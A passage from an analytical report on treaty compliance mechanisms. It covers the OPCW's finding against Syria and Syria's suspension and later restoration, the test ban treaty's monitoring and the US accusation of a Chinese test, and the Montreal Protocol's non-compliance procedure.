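The team insisted that it was not a court. It could not convict anyone, and it had no authority to make "final findings of non-compliance", which it left to the Council and the Conference. This formally limited the secretariat to establishing facts.

In practice, the report left those organs little to decide about whether Syria had breached the convention. Members promise never to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, and a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, so if a Syrian air force plane dropped sarin, Syria broke the treaty. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) described the report as the secretariat's first formal charge that a member had used such weapons. The Council could still reject the evidence, but otherwise the only real question was how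 to respond.

The IAEA's inspectors rarely put their Board in this position. An unexplained uranium particle may point to a weapons programme, poor bookkeeping or old contamination, so the Board has to judge what it means. A fact-finding team's power therefore depends partly on how simple the obligation it is checking is, because the simpler the rule, the closer the team's factual findings come to establishing a breach.

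### From the report to the suspension

Forty delegations put a draft decision to the Council, but members failed to reach consensus on it. On 9 July 2020 the Council adopted it by 29 votes to 3, with China, Iran and Russia against and nine members abstaining. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained, even with only three of the Council's 41 members opposed.

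The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve all outstanding questions about its original 2013 declaration. It recommended that the Conference act under Article XII if Syria missed the deadline. It also ordered inspections twice a year at the two airbases named in the report, but in May 2026 the secretariat was still waiting for safe conditions to begin them.

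Syria had done none of the three things by October 2020. The pandemic had split the Conference's annual session into two parts, so members did not vote on a penalty until 21 April 2021. A proposal led by France to suspend Syria's rights as a member passed by 87 votes to 15. Quinn and Masterson (2021) noted in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that this was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights.

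| Date | Organ | Decision | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Conference | Secretariat to identify perpetrators in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 |
| July 2020 | Council | 90-day deadline for Syria | 29 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspension of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 |

The 2018 abstention figure comes from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute; The Trench gives 27. The 87 states that voted for suspension in 2021 made up 45 per cent of the membership. Under the Council's rule, which counts every member, the proposal would have needed 129 votes. Another 34 states abstained, and 57 were absent, barred from voting by unpaid contributions or not registered for the session.

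Russia and Syria presented the case as a Western campaign. The votes only partly support that claim. More states voted yes than no in every regional group, but in Africa 11 voted yes and 16 abstained, and in Asia as many abstained as voted yes. Opposition had also shrunk since 2018. Eight states, including India and South Africa, moved from voting no to abstaining, while only Botswana and the Philippines moved from no to yes. The Trench notes that the figures cannot show why governments changed their positions.

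Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference or the Council, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. It remained a member, with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

The suspension came just over a year after the team's report and four years after the attacks. Much of the delay came before the report, when no one had a mandate to attribute the attacks. The Council's decision also went to the UN, where the Security Council could have ordered stronger measures. The Security Council met regularly on Syria's chemical weapons in 2020 but remained divided.

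### How Syria got its vote back

Bashar al-Assad's government still had not completed any of the three measures when rebels overthrew it in December 2024, more than three years after the suspension. The new government recognised the secretariat's mandates, including the team's, and opened sites and archives to inspectors.

The 2021 decision allowed Syria to regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures. In May 2026, he reported that it had completed none of them. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), 19 of the 26 issues that the secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 were still open.

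The members later bypassed their own condition for restoring Syria's rights. In November 2025 the Conference authorised the Council to restore them "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to include facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old government had left out. On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by adopting decision EC-112/DEC.7 by consensus. Qatar proposed the decision, and 66 other states co-sponsored it.

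The OPCW said Syria regained its voting rights because of a "significant change in circumstances" (Taha 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). On the same day, the Council approved plans for verifying storage and destruction at two Syrian sites. Abdulghany stresses in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria still has to complete the 2020 measures and that the decision to restore its rights does not affect anyone's criminal responsibility for the attacks.

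The treaty allowed members to do this, because Article XII lets a suspension last until the state "undertakes the necessary action" to conform, which is a looser condition than the one the Conference set in 2021. It would have made little sense to keep punishing a government that was helping inspectors find its predecessor's weapons. But a future violator may conclude that such conditions are negotiable, whatever the members say about precedent.

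### What the newly found weapons show

Inspectors returned to Syria in March 2025. They had a list of more than 100 suspected locations on top of the 26 that Syria had declared, and by May 2026 they had visited over 20. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 the secretariat reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents.

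These discoveries confirm that Syria's declaration was incomplete, which the secretariat had maintained for years and the Assad government had denied. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that former Syrian weapons experts said the same in interviews. The discoveries also support an inference that the Conference drew in 2018 and the Council in 2020: if Syria was still using chemical weapons after it had supposedly given them all up, it must have kept some.

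The discoveries are weaker evidence of who carried out particular attacks. They undermine the defence that Syria had no chemical weapons left to use in 2017, which makes the finding on sarin at Ltamenah more credible, but the secretariat has not publicly linked any of the recovered bombs to that attack. The discoveries are even weaker evidence on the chlorine attacks, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical that an air force could obtain without a secret stockpile.

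Syria's new leaders fought Assad and have an interest in exposing his crimes, so it matters that the secretariat took its own samples and had outside laboratories analyse them. But the secretariat does not fully control the evidence. In January 2026, Syria was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

Military records could test the team's conclusions more directly. The secretariat has asked Syria for logs, daily reports and flight records that may be relevant. The team has continued its work since Syria's change of government. In its fifth report, in January 2026, it concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

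### Beyond Syria

The team's mandate to name perpetrators on its own initiative covers only Syria. The 2018 decision affirms that perpetrators should be identified wherever a chemical attack takes place on a member's territory, but it gives the secretariat a much smaller role outside Syria. A member investigating a possible attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for technical experts to help identify those responsible.

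This works when the victim's government wants an answer, but not when that government is the suspect. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who fell ill on a flight inside Russia. The OPCW found a nerve agent of the Novichok family in his samples. Fifty-eight states demanded accountability in a joint statement, but since the poisoning took place in Russia, only Russia could have asked for help under this rule.

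Ukraine, which accuses Russian forces of using chemical weapons on its territory, is in a better position. It can investigate and ask the secretariat to help identify those responsible, and Russia cannot veto that request. But under the 2018 decision, Ukraine cannot get a standing team that selects its own cases and reports its conclusions to the Council. To create one, the Conference would have to adopt a new decision by consensus or by two-thirds of the members voting.

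## The nuclear test ban treaty: shared sensor data with no verdict from the secretariat

In 2018 the OPCW's members told their secretariat to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) gives its secretariat much less authority. The staff coordinate a worldwide network of sensors and analyse the recordings, but governments judge whether a tremor was a bomb or an earthquake.

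### What the data centre does

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. To detect them, it provides for 321 monitoring stations: 170 record seismic waves, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 pick up very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 monitor the oceans. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre, part of the secretariat of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna.

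The centre works out where and when each event happened and how large it was. It then screens out events that appear natural, or man-made but non-nuclear, such as mine blasts. An event stays on the list if the centre could not screen it out, but this is not a finding that the event was a nuclear test.

Under paragraph 18 of Part I of the Protocol, the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements remain the responsibility of the member states (CTBTO, 2023). Governments therefore decide what happened as well as whether it was a breach. IAEA and OPCW staff also leave the formal finding of a breach to governments, but they draw conclusions about what happened, for instance that an aircraft dropped sarin.

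A member can ask the centre to help identify the source of a particular event. The centre's experts do the analysis, but the Protocol treats the result as the product of the state that asked for it. All members can see the result and have equal access to all the network's data, raw or processed.

The host countries own and operate the stations, which gives them some control over the evidence. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites the US State Department's 2020 compliance report, which noted a Chinese practice of blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors in China.

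### From a suspicious event to a decision

Articles IV and V of the treaty (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996) set out what happens if a member suspects a test. The member should first try to clear the matter up, if possible. It can ask the other state directly, which must answer within 48 hours, or go through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. If the Council route produces no satisfactory answer after a second request, the member can call a Council meeting, where the Council may recommend measures without any inspection.

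Any member can also request an on-site inspection straight away. The request must rest on data from the network, technical information from the requesting state's own satellites or sensors, or both, so an informant's report alone would not be enough. The Director-General asks the suspected state to explain within 72 hours. The Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request, so its members may have a day or less to consider the reply.

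Approval requires at least 30 of 51 votes. The requesting state and the suspected state may speak but not vote, whereas an accused state on the IAEA Board keeps its vote. The threshold of 30 looks like a compromise, midway between a simple majority of all members (26) and two-thirds (34). The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) does record that the five nuclear powers made deals with one another on significant aspects of verification.

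Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 60 days. The Council votes again if they want to stay longer or drill.

| Council decision | Time limit | Votes needed, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an inspection | 96 hours after the request | 30 in favour |
| Stop the inspection after the team's progress report, due within 25 days of approval | 72 hours after the report | 26 in favour of stopping |
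| Allow drilling | 72 hours after the proposal | 26 in favour |
| Extend the inspection by up to 70 days | 72 hours after the request | 26 in favour |
| Keep the inspection going when the team recommends ending it | 72 hours after the recommendation | 34 in favour of continuing |
| Conclude that a state has broken the treaty | None | 34 in favour |

The inspectors' report is a factual account of what they did, what they found and how much access they had. They are also supposed to gather any facts they can that might help identify who set off an explosion. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft, and the Director-General attaches its comments to the final version. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can also have their observations attached.

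The Council then reviews the report and must address whether any non-compliance has occurred. The treaty sets no special majority for this decision, so it falls under the general rule for matters of substance, which requires two-thirds of all members. Concluding that a state broke the treaty therefore takes four more votes than sending inspectors there.

The ban on voting extends to later Council deliberations "related to the inspection", which should include this review. But if the Council took up a suspicion without an inspection, nothing in the treaty would stop an accused member from voting on its own case. Nor would anything stop it from voting in the Conference, which uses the same decision rule as the OPCW's Conference.

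The penalties closely follow the OPCW's. The Conference can suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a problem by the deadline, or recommend collective measures. It can also bring a case to the attention of the United Nations, and the Council can do the same if the matter is urgent. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree.

The Council must also consider whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If the Council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay the secretariat's costs. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

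### The Council does not yet exist

None of this procedure is available yet, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s. Nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Any one of the nine can keep the Council from forming, which is a stronger veto than any member would have once the Council began work.

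Support elsewhere is nearly universal. According to the CTBTO (2026), 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it by February 2026. It also lists 307 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories as operating. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that Tonga has since ratified the treaty and that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

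A Preparatory Commission of signatory states governs the organisation for now. Its provisional secretariat, led by Executive Secretary Robert Floyd, can collect and analyse data but cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site. No organ can decide that a state has broken the treaty.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea tested nuclear devices six times between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's monitoring network detected all six, which are the only declared nuclear tests of this century, according to the CTBTO (2025). Governments condemned them, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions under its own powers. The lack of a CTBT verdict made little difference, because North Korea had announced the tests itself. It had also never joined the treaty, so it had no CTBT obligation to break.

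The secretariat's head could still speak out. When reports in 2022 suggested that North Korea might test again, Floyd urged it to join the treaty and renew its 2018 commitment to suspend testing (CTBTO, 2022). The North Korean tests are good evidence that the sensors work, but they show little about how governments would handle a small explosion that the suspected state denied.

### The accusation against China

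Such a case arose on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. DiNanno said China had hidden its testing through "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

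Floyd responded the same day in a statement published by the CTBTO (2026). He said the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On reports of possible tests "in the hundreds of tonnes", he said it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the statement to refute the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

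On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the explosion had occurred at 9:18 Greenwich time and registered a magnitude of about 2.75. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that the signal came from a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the CTBTO's network. Floyd then said in a second statement that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 9:18. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

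In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in his second statement. The statements are compatible if the first ruled out only a signal as large as that of an ordinary explosion of hundreds of tonnes. But a casual reader could easily have taken the first statement to mean that the sensor data ruled out a Chinese test, and the second shows that the data did not.

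Outside experts could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found that the signal had features consistent with an explosion, but that a natural earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite imagery analysis*, found nothing conclusive in satellite images of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

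The size of the supposed explosion is just as uncertain. Osugi cites a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in rock can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. If China used such a cavity, the true yield would have been between 60 and 600 tonnes.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) shows how much the centre's routine processing can miss. Kitov searched the network's data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals resembling those of earlier events in the region. His software found 30 possible events, whereas the centre's reviewed bulletin listed one. The timing of the 30 suggested that most came from mining and other industry. No analyst had checked them, and Kitov did not identify any as a nuclear test.

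### What an inspection could have added

If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have demanded an explanation from China within 48 hours or requested an inspection. Osugi thinks consultations would probably have helped clear up the concern. An inspection would have been harder, because a single one could not have covered both of the locations that Floyd gave. They are about 59 kilometres apart, and an inspection area may not stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction. Osugi also puts them more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur site, though with so little data the true locations could be quite different.

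The delay would also have made evidence harder to find, because the United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, and aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases fade within weeks or months. Even if inspectors had found clear evidence, the Council would have needed 34 votes to conclude that China had broken the treaty, and China could have vetoed any sanctions in the UN Security Council.

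The treaty also leaves room for dispute because it bans any nuclear explosion without defining one. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes the "zero-yield" reading that nuclear-armed states have largely followed, which prohibits any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Such a test can be far too small for the network to identify, so a state could break the rule without producing a recognisable signal.

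### Trusted data, disputed meaning

The argument for open data is that governments can check the recordings themselves instead of having to trust the secretariat's conclusions. The China case gives this some support, since the United States based its public charge on a recording from the CTBTO's network, and China quoted the CTBTO's head in its defence. In the INF dispute, by contrast, the American evidence was largely secret, so outsiders had almost nothing to examine.

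But the shared data did not lead to agreement. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw saw very little possibility that the event was anything other than an explosion, and he would not say whether the United States had other intelligence. NORSAR was free to give a verdict but could not reach one because the evidence was too thin, so the rule against verdicts does not explain the stalemate. Above all, the case lacked an inspection.

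But the rule had a drawback. Journalists asked Floyd what had happened, and China treated his carefully worded reply as a ruling in its favour. He had to answer in a few sentences, with no agreed way to express how sure his staff were, whereas the OPCW's investigators had a published standard of proof and set out their reasoning at length. A secretariat could publish an assessment on a graded scale that includes "inconclusive" and still leave governments to decide whether there had been a breach.

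Leaving the judgment to governments also favours those that can afford their own experts. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing China allegedly conducts. A smaller country can get free help from the data centre, but any conclusion it draws counts as its own, so it would have to accuse a nuclear power in its own name.

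## The Montreal Protocol: a ten-member committee that treats breach as a problem to fix

Unlike the test ban treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rarely relies on states accusing each other. Members report their own production and trade every year, and a state that cannot keep within its limits can report itself. A committee of ten governments then works out with that state how to return to compliance, often with international funding.

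Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, links this mild approach to the order of the negotiations. The United States proposed an elaborate compliance procedure too late in the talks for the parties to agree on one, so the treaty only required them to settle the matter later. They adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992, after accepting strict limits. Governments that doubted they could meet those limits had little reason to want a strong procedure. The United States also became less keen, because it could have been found in breach under one over its payments to the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply.

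### How a case starts and ends

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* contains the 1992 text, which provides three ways to open a case:

- Another party can write to the secretariat with its concerns and supporting information. The secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the state concerned, which normally has three months to reply.
- The secretariat can act if it notices a possible breach while preparing its report on the parties' data. It first asks the state for information, and informs the Committee if it gets no answer within three months or cannot resolve the matter through diplomacy.
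- A state can report itself if it cannot comply fully despite its "best, bona fide efforts". It has to explain what it thinks caused the problem.

The parties amended the procedure in 1998 so that a state could not stall a complaint by staying silent. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10*, the secretariat sends a reminder after three months and passes the complaint to the Committee within six, with or without a reply.

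The Meeting of the Parties, which includes all parties to the treaty, elects the ten members of the Implementation Committee for two-year terms. In practice, each of the UN's five regional groups gets two seats. Committee members represent their governments. Negotiators considered appointing independent experts instead, but some governments feared losing control over decisions on non-compliance, according to *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009).

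The Committee normally meets twice a year. It has no inspectors and can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. Since 1998 it has had to identify the facts and possible causes of each case "as best it can". Its stated aim is "an amicable solution" that respects the treaty. It sends a recommendation to the Meeting of the Parties, which makes the final decision. In 1998 governments considered adding a right of appeal, but nobody supported it.

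A state involved in a case can explain itself to the Committee but takes no part in drafting or adopting the recommendation, even if it is a member. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) records that, in line with this rule, the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the meeting while the Committee discussed a group of states, including theirs, that had missed a deadline for reporting data. It also records that Lebanon and Saudi Arabia stayed out of the discussion of Israel's case, although neither was a party to it.

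The rule applies only to the Committee's recommendation. The procedure does not stop the accused state from opposing the decision when it reaches the Meeting of the Parties, but by then the outcome is usually settled, because the Meeting tends to adopt the Committee's drafts without debate. In 2003 it adopted all 33 without changes.

The procedure sets no majority for the Committee either. Treves and colleagues conclude that the general rules for the Protocol's meetings apply, which would mean a majority of members present and voting. The parties prefer consensus, which can leave the Committee unable to meet. In November 2025 they could not agree on an Eastern European candidate for the Committee, and so failed to fill five of its ten seats. The Committee could not meet until the parties filled them at an extraordinary session in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights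 and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The session took less than an hour. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that Uzbekistan had withdrawn its candidacy to allow agreement on Azerbaijan.

The Meeting of the Parties can choose from three kinds of measures, listed as items A, B and C. Item A is assistance, such as money, technology, training or help with collecting data. Item B is a caution. Item C suspends specific rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the chemicals it controls. Lawyers disagree on whether the parties must try the milder measures first.

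### Russia asks for five more years

Industrialised countries had to give up halons, used in fire extinguishers, by 1994, and the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and foam, by 1996. Russia warned that it would miss the CFC deadline and asked for a five-year grace period for itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, whose economies were in upheaval after the end of communism. It wanted the Meeting of the Parties to decide, but the request went to the Committee, which in 1995 treated it as the first case of states reporting themselves.

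The Committee divided the joint request into separate cases. Poland and Bulgaria still had a chance of complying in 1996, so the Committee postponed their cases. It told Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to submit plans for returning to compliance, found the first versions inadequate, and asked for more technical detail and a firmer political commitment. It was willing to accept a delay but did not change the treaty's limits for them.

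The Committee's influence came mainly from funding that another body controlled. None of the five countries counted as developing, so they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund, was ready to pay for projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, but wanted the Committee to approve their plans first. The Meeting of the Parties then made the aid conditional on each country settling with the Committee any questions about its reports and actions. Russia had ignored repeated requests for basic data, even for estimates. It supplied the full data only after the Committee made them a condition of approving its plan.

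Trade was harder to settle. Russia was the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union and hoped to earn foreign currency by selling recycled chemicals abroad. In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties considered a draft decision restricting Russia's exports. Russia objected and demanded a formal vote, but the Meeting adopted the decision by what Treves and colleagues call "consensus minus one". The secretariat explained that when only one party objected, the usual practice was to treat a decision as adopted by consensus and record the objection. If consensus had required that no party object, Russia could have blocked a measure against itself.

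The compromise left the decision's meaning unclear. Treves and colleagues describe it as a ban on Russian trade in these chemicals outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Victor reads it more narrowly, as a ban on re-exporting Russian chemicals through other members, with no explicit ban on direct sales to developing countries. He also notes that many observers privately doubted Russia's data and that nobody had an independent way to check them.

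### Reporting oneself and correcting the record

Israel used the same self-reporting route in September 2025. In 2024 it had consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the refrigerants that replaced many CFCs, against a limit of 1.60. ODP-tonnes weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. During the war that began in 2023, the government had lifted import limits for defence and medical cooling systems. By the time its representative appeared before the Committee in July 2026, Israel could report consumption of only 0.47 ODP-tonnes for 2025.

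Although Israel had reported its own breach, the Committee still drafted a decision recording that the country had exceeded its limit. The draft imposes no immediate penalty. In it, the Committee welcomes Israel's explanation and plan, and keeps the country in good standing as long as it meets its targets. The Committee also cautions that failing to return to compliance could lead to measures under item C.

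Some apparent breaches may come from poor records. Mali reported consuming more than four times its 2024 limit for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that the parties added to the Protocol in 2016. Mali said the limit was too low because its early data had missed much of the market, and asked for a higher baseline. Its only evidence was signed declarations from importers. The Committee found this insufficient, but gave Mali more time because conflict had disrupted its record-keeping.

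### North Korea loses the right to trade

North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019. The Multilateral Fund had already approved $22.9 million to help it comply with the Protocol, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15*. The parties accepted a plan for it to return to compliance by 2023. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* kept it eligible for assistance as long as it met its targets, subject to UN Security Council resolutions.

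It then missed its targets in three of the next five years. The table's figures are in ODP-tonnes and come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*. The limits for 2021 and 2023 come from North Korea's plan. The 2024 limits are the Protocol's own, which were looser than the plan's final targets.

| Year | Production | Limit | Consumption | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
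| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

North Korea's excess production in 2021 could do as much damage to the ozone layer as ten kilograms of CFC-11. A breach that small is visible only because the limit is a number and the state reported its own figure without rounding it down.

The Committee asked for an explanation in five recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties warned North Korea in three decisions. In November 2025 the Meeting suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and the other parties. This was the first time it had applied item C, more than three decades after adopting the list. The decision still presented the suspension as a way "to assist" North Korea in returning to compliance.

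The suspension probably had little economic effect. No party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, although a few reported small imports from it in 2025. North Korea called the measure unacceptable and said its plan had always depended on equipment and technology that never arrived. In July 2026 it told the secretariat that it could not comply because Security Council sanctions had cut off assistance. UN agencies confirmed that the sanctions had ended their HCFC work there, but North Korea had not asked for the advice and other non-financial help that they could still provide.

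The Committee responded by urging North Korea to set up a reliable channel to the secretariat, and said a third party might help if that failed. It also asked the secretariat to study what the sanctions allowed and whether an online workshop was feasible. The trade suspension lasts until the parties decide otherwise or North Korea returns to compliance, which the Committee will judge from North Korea's own data. Reporting lower figures could therefore be enough to end the suspension, even if the figures were false.

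### A breach that nobody reported

Manufacturers once widely used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. A second study, in 2019, combined measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how gases move through the atmosphere. According to the Ozone Secretariat, this study traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the unexpected emissions to eastern China. There were too few stations to locate the rest.

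The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China emitted about 13,400 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2017, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. That was about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013. For comparison, North Korea's excess production in 2024 was 3.7 tonnes in ozone-weighted terms. Emissions and production are different measures, since gas can leak from foam for years, but the gap is enormous.

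The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in Britain, surveyed foam companies in China, and more than 85 per cent confirmed using CFC-11, according to the EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*. Chinese authorities also found illegal use, and the government promised to keep cracking down. According to Dialogue Earth, a panel of technical experts that advises the parties considered new, unreported production the most likely explanation for the emissions, but did not say who was responsible.

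The parties adopted decisions reminding all parties to report their data and fight illegal activity. They do not appear to have found China in non-compliance. Under the procedure, another party could have brought a case, submitting the atmospheric studies as supporting information. The secretariat could also have asked China for an explanation, and Treves and colleagues think the procedure's wording lets it rely on informal sources.

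Once opened, such a case would have depended on official data. The secretariat can question a state's figures, but if a discrepancy remains, the state's figures stand. The Committee also could not have visited the factories without an invitation. There was thus good evidence that the Protocol's data were wrong, but the procedure offered no reliable way to replace them.

Even so, EIA (2021) reported that CFC-11 emissions were falling again, and credited China with several nationwide measures. But the exact scale of the unexpected emissions was still unknown, as was the amount of gas left in existing foam and equipment. The cases Chinese authorities had uncovered did not account for the emissions scientists had measured.

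The same weakness affects HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas formed in making a common refrigerant. Scientists have measured far higher emissions than countries' reports imply. Megumi Seki, the head of the secretariat, said her office took the amounts that countries reported destroying "at the face value" and had no non-compliance cases under investigation, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*.

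The parties have started to pay for better monitoring. The first decision in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) concerns regional measurements of the gases that the Protocol controls. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects and another $1.8 million to help run three planned stations. Much of the existing monitoring depends on the United States, where government science agencies faced cuts. At a meeting in July 2025, several parties warned against relying on "just one country to do the heavy lifting", according to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. More stations would make a large hidden source easier to detect, but the Committee would still need a rule for what to do when measurements contradict a government's report.

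### Why the procedure works, and its limits

Fitzmaurice (2024), in *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*, argues for a facilitative approach, which favours help over punishment, because many states break environmental treaties when they lack the means to comply. The paper describes such procedures as very effective. The Montreal Protocol's record gives this view some support. In 1995 about half the parties had still not reported their data for 1993, but by July 2026 every party except Armenia had reported for 2024.

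Victor found that the Multilateral Fund had a much greater influence on data reporting in developing countries than the Committee did. The Committee's questions helped when a country could answer them easily. In 1993 it summoned nine states to explain their missing data; six came, and five brought the figures or sent them shortly before. The threat of losing aid also worked. When the Committee recommended withdrawing Mauritania's status as a developing country under the treaty, which would have ended its access to the Fund's money, the missing data arrived within days.

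Breaches of the Protocol are also easier to establish and admit than breaches of most arms control treaties. Each party has a numerical limit, so comparing its data with that limit is enough to establish a breach, and nobody has to judge its intentions. Most cases involve small quantities of refrigerants for which substitutes exist. A government can admit to using too much of one without exposing a military secret or giving a rival an advantage. These conditions make it easier for parties to report their own breaches, and help explain why, by 2009, no party had formally accused another or taken one to court or arbitration under the ozone treaties.

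Critics can fairly object that the procedure has seldom faced a powerful state that was deliberately cheating. Russia was powerful, but it came forward and needed money. North Korea defied the parties for years, but it was already isolated, and its own data established the breach. The treatment of the Multilateral Fund also suggests that members avoid cases that could lose them a major power's cooperation. By the mid-1990s, donors owed $119 million, or 22 per cent of agreed contributions, yet the Committee had never taken up the issue. The United States regarded its payments as voluntary, and other donors did not want to endanger the deal by raising the question of whether payment was required.

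The CFC-11 case is the closest the Protocol has come to such a test, but the evidence does not show that China's government planned or approved the illegal production. If local firms were hiding it from the authorities, publicity and quiet pressure may have worked better than a formal accusation, which could have made China less willing to cooperate. The fall in emissions fits that explanation. But the fall depended on the government's willingness to act once outsiders had exposed the problem, and the Committee could not have compelled an unwilling government.

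## Security Council panels of experts and the end of the North Korea panel

The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee has no investigators, so it relies mainly on figures that governments supply. The UN Security Council, by contrast, has often appointed investigators to find out who is breaking its sanctions, which can bind every UN member. A panel of experts is a small group of independent specialists whom the UN Secretary-General appoints for a fixed term, usually a year. It reports to a sanctions committee, which includes all 15 Council members and acts by consensus. One such panel monitored the sanctions on North Korea for almost 15 years, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024.

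### How the panel worked

The Council created the panel in June 2009, in resolution 1874, to help the committee that had overseen sanctions on North Korea since 2006. The Council asked for up to seven experts for an initial year, according to the UN's summary of the resolution. The panel later had eight members, based in New York, with backgrounds in fields such as nuclear technology, customs, finance and shipping.

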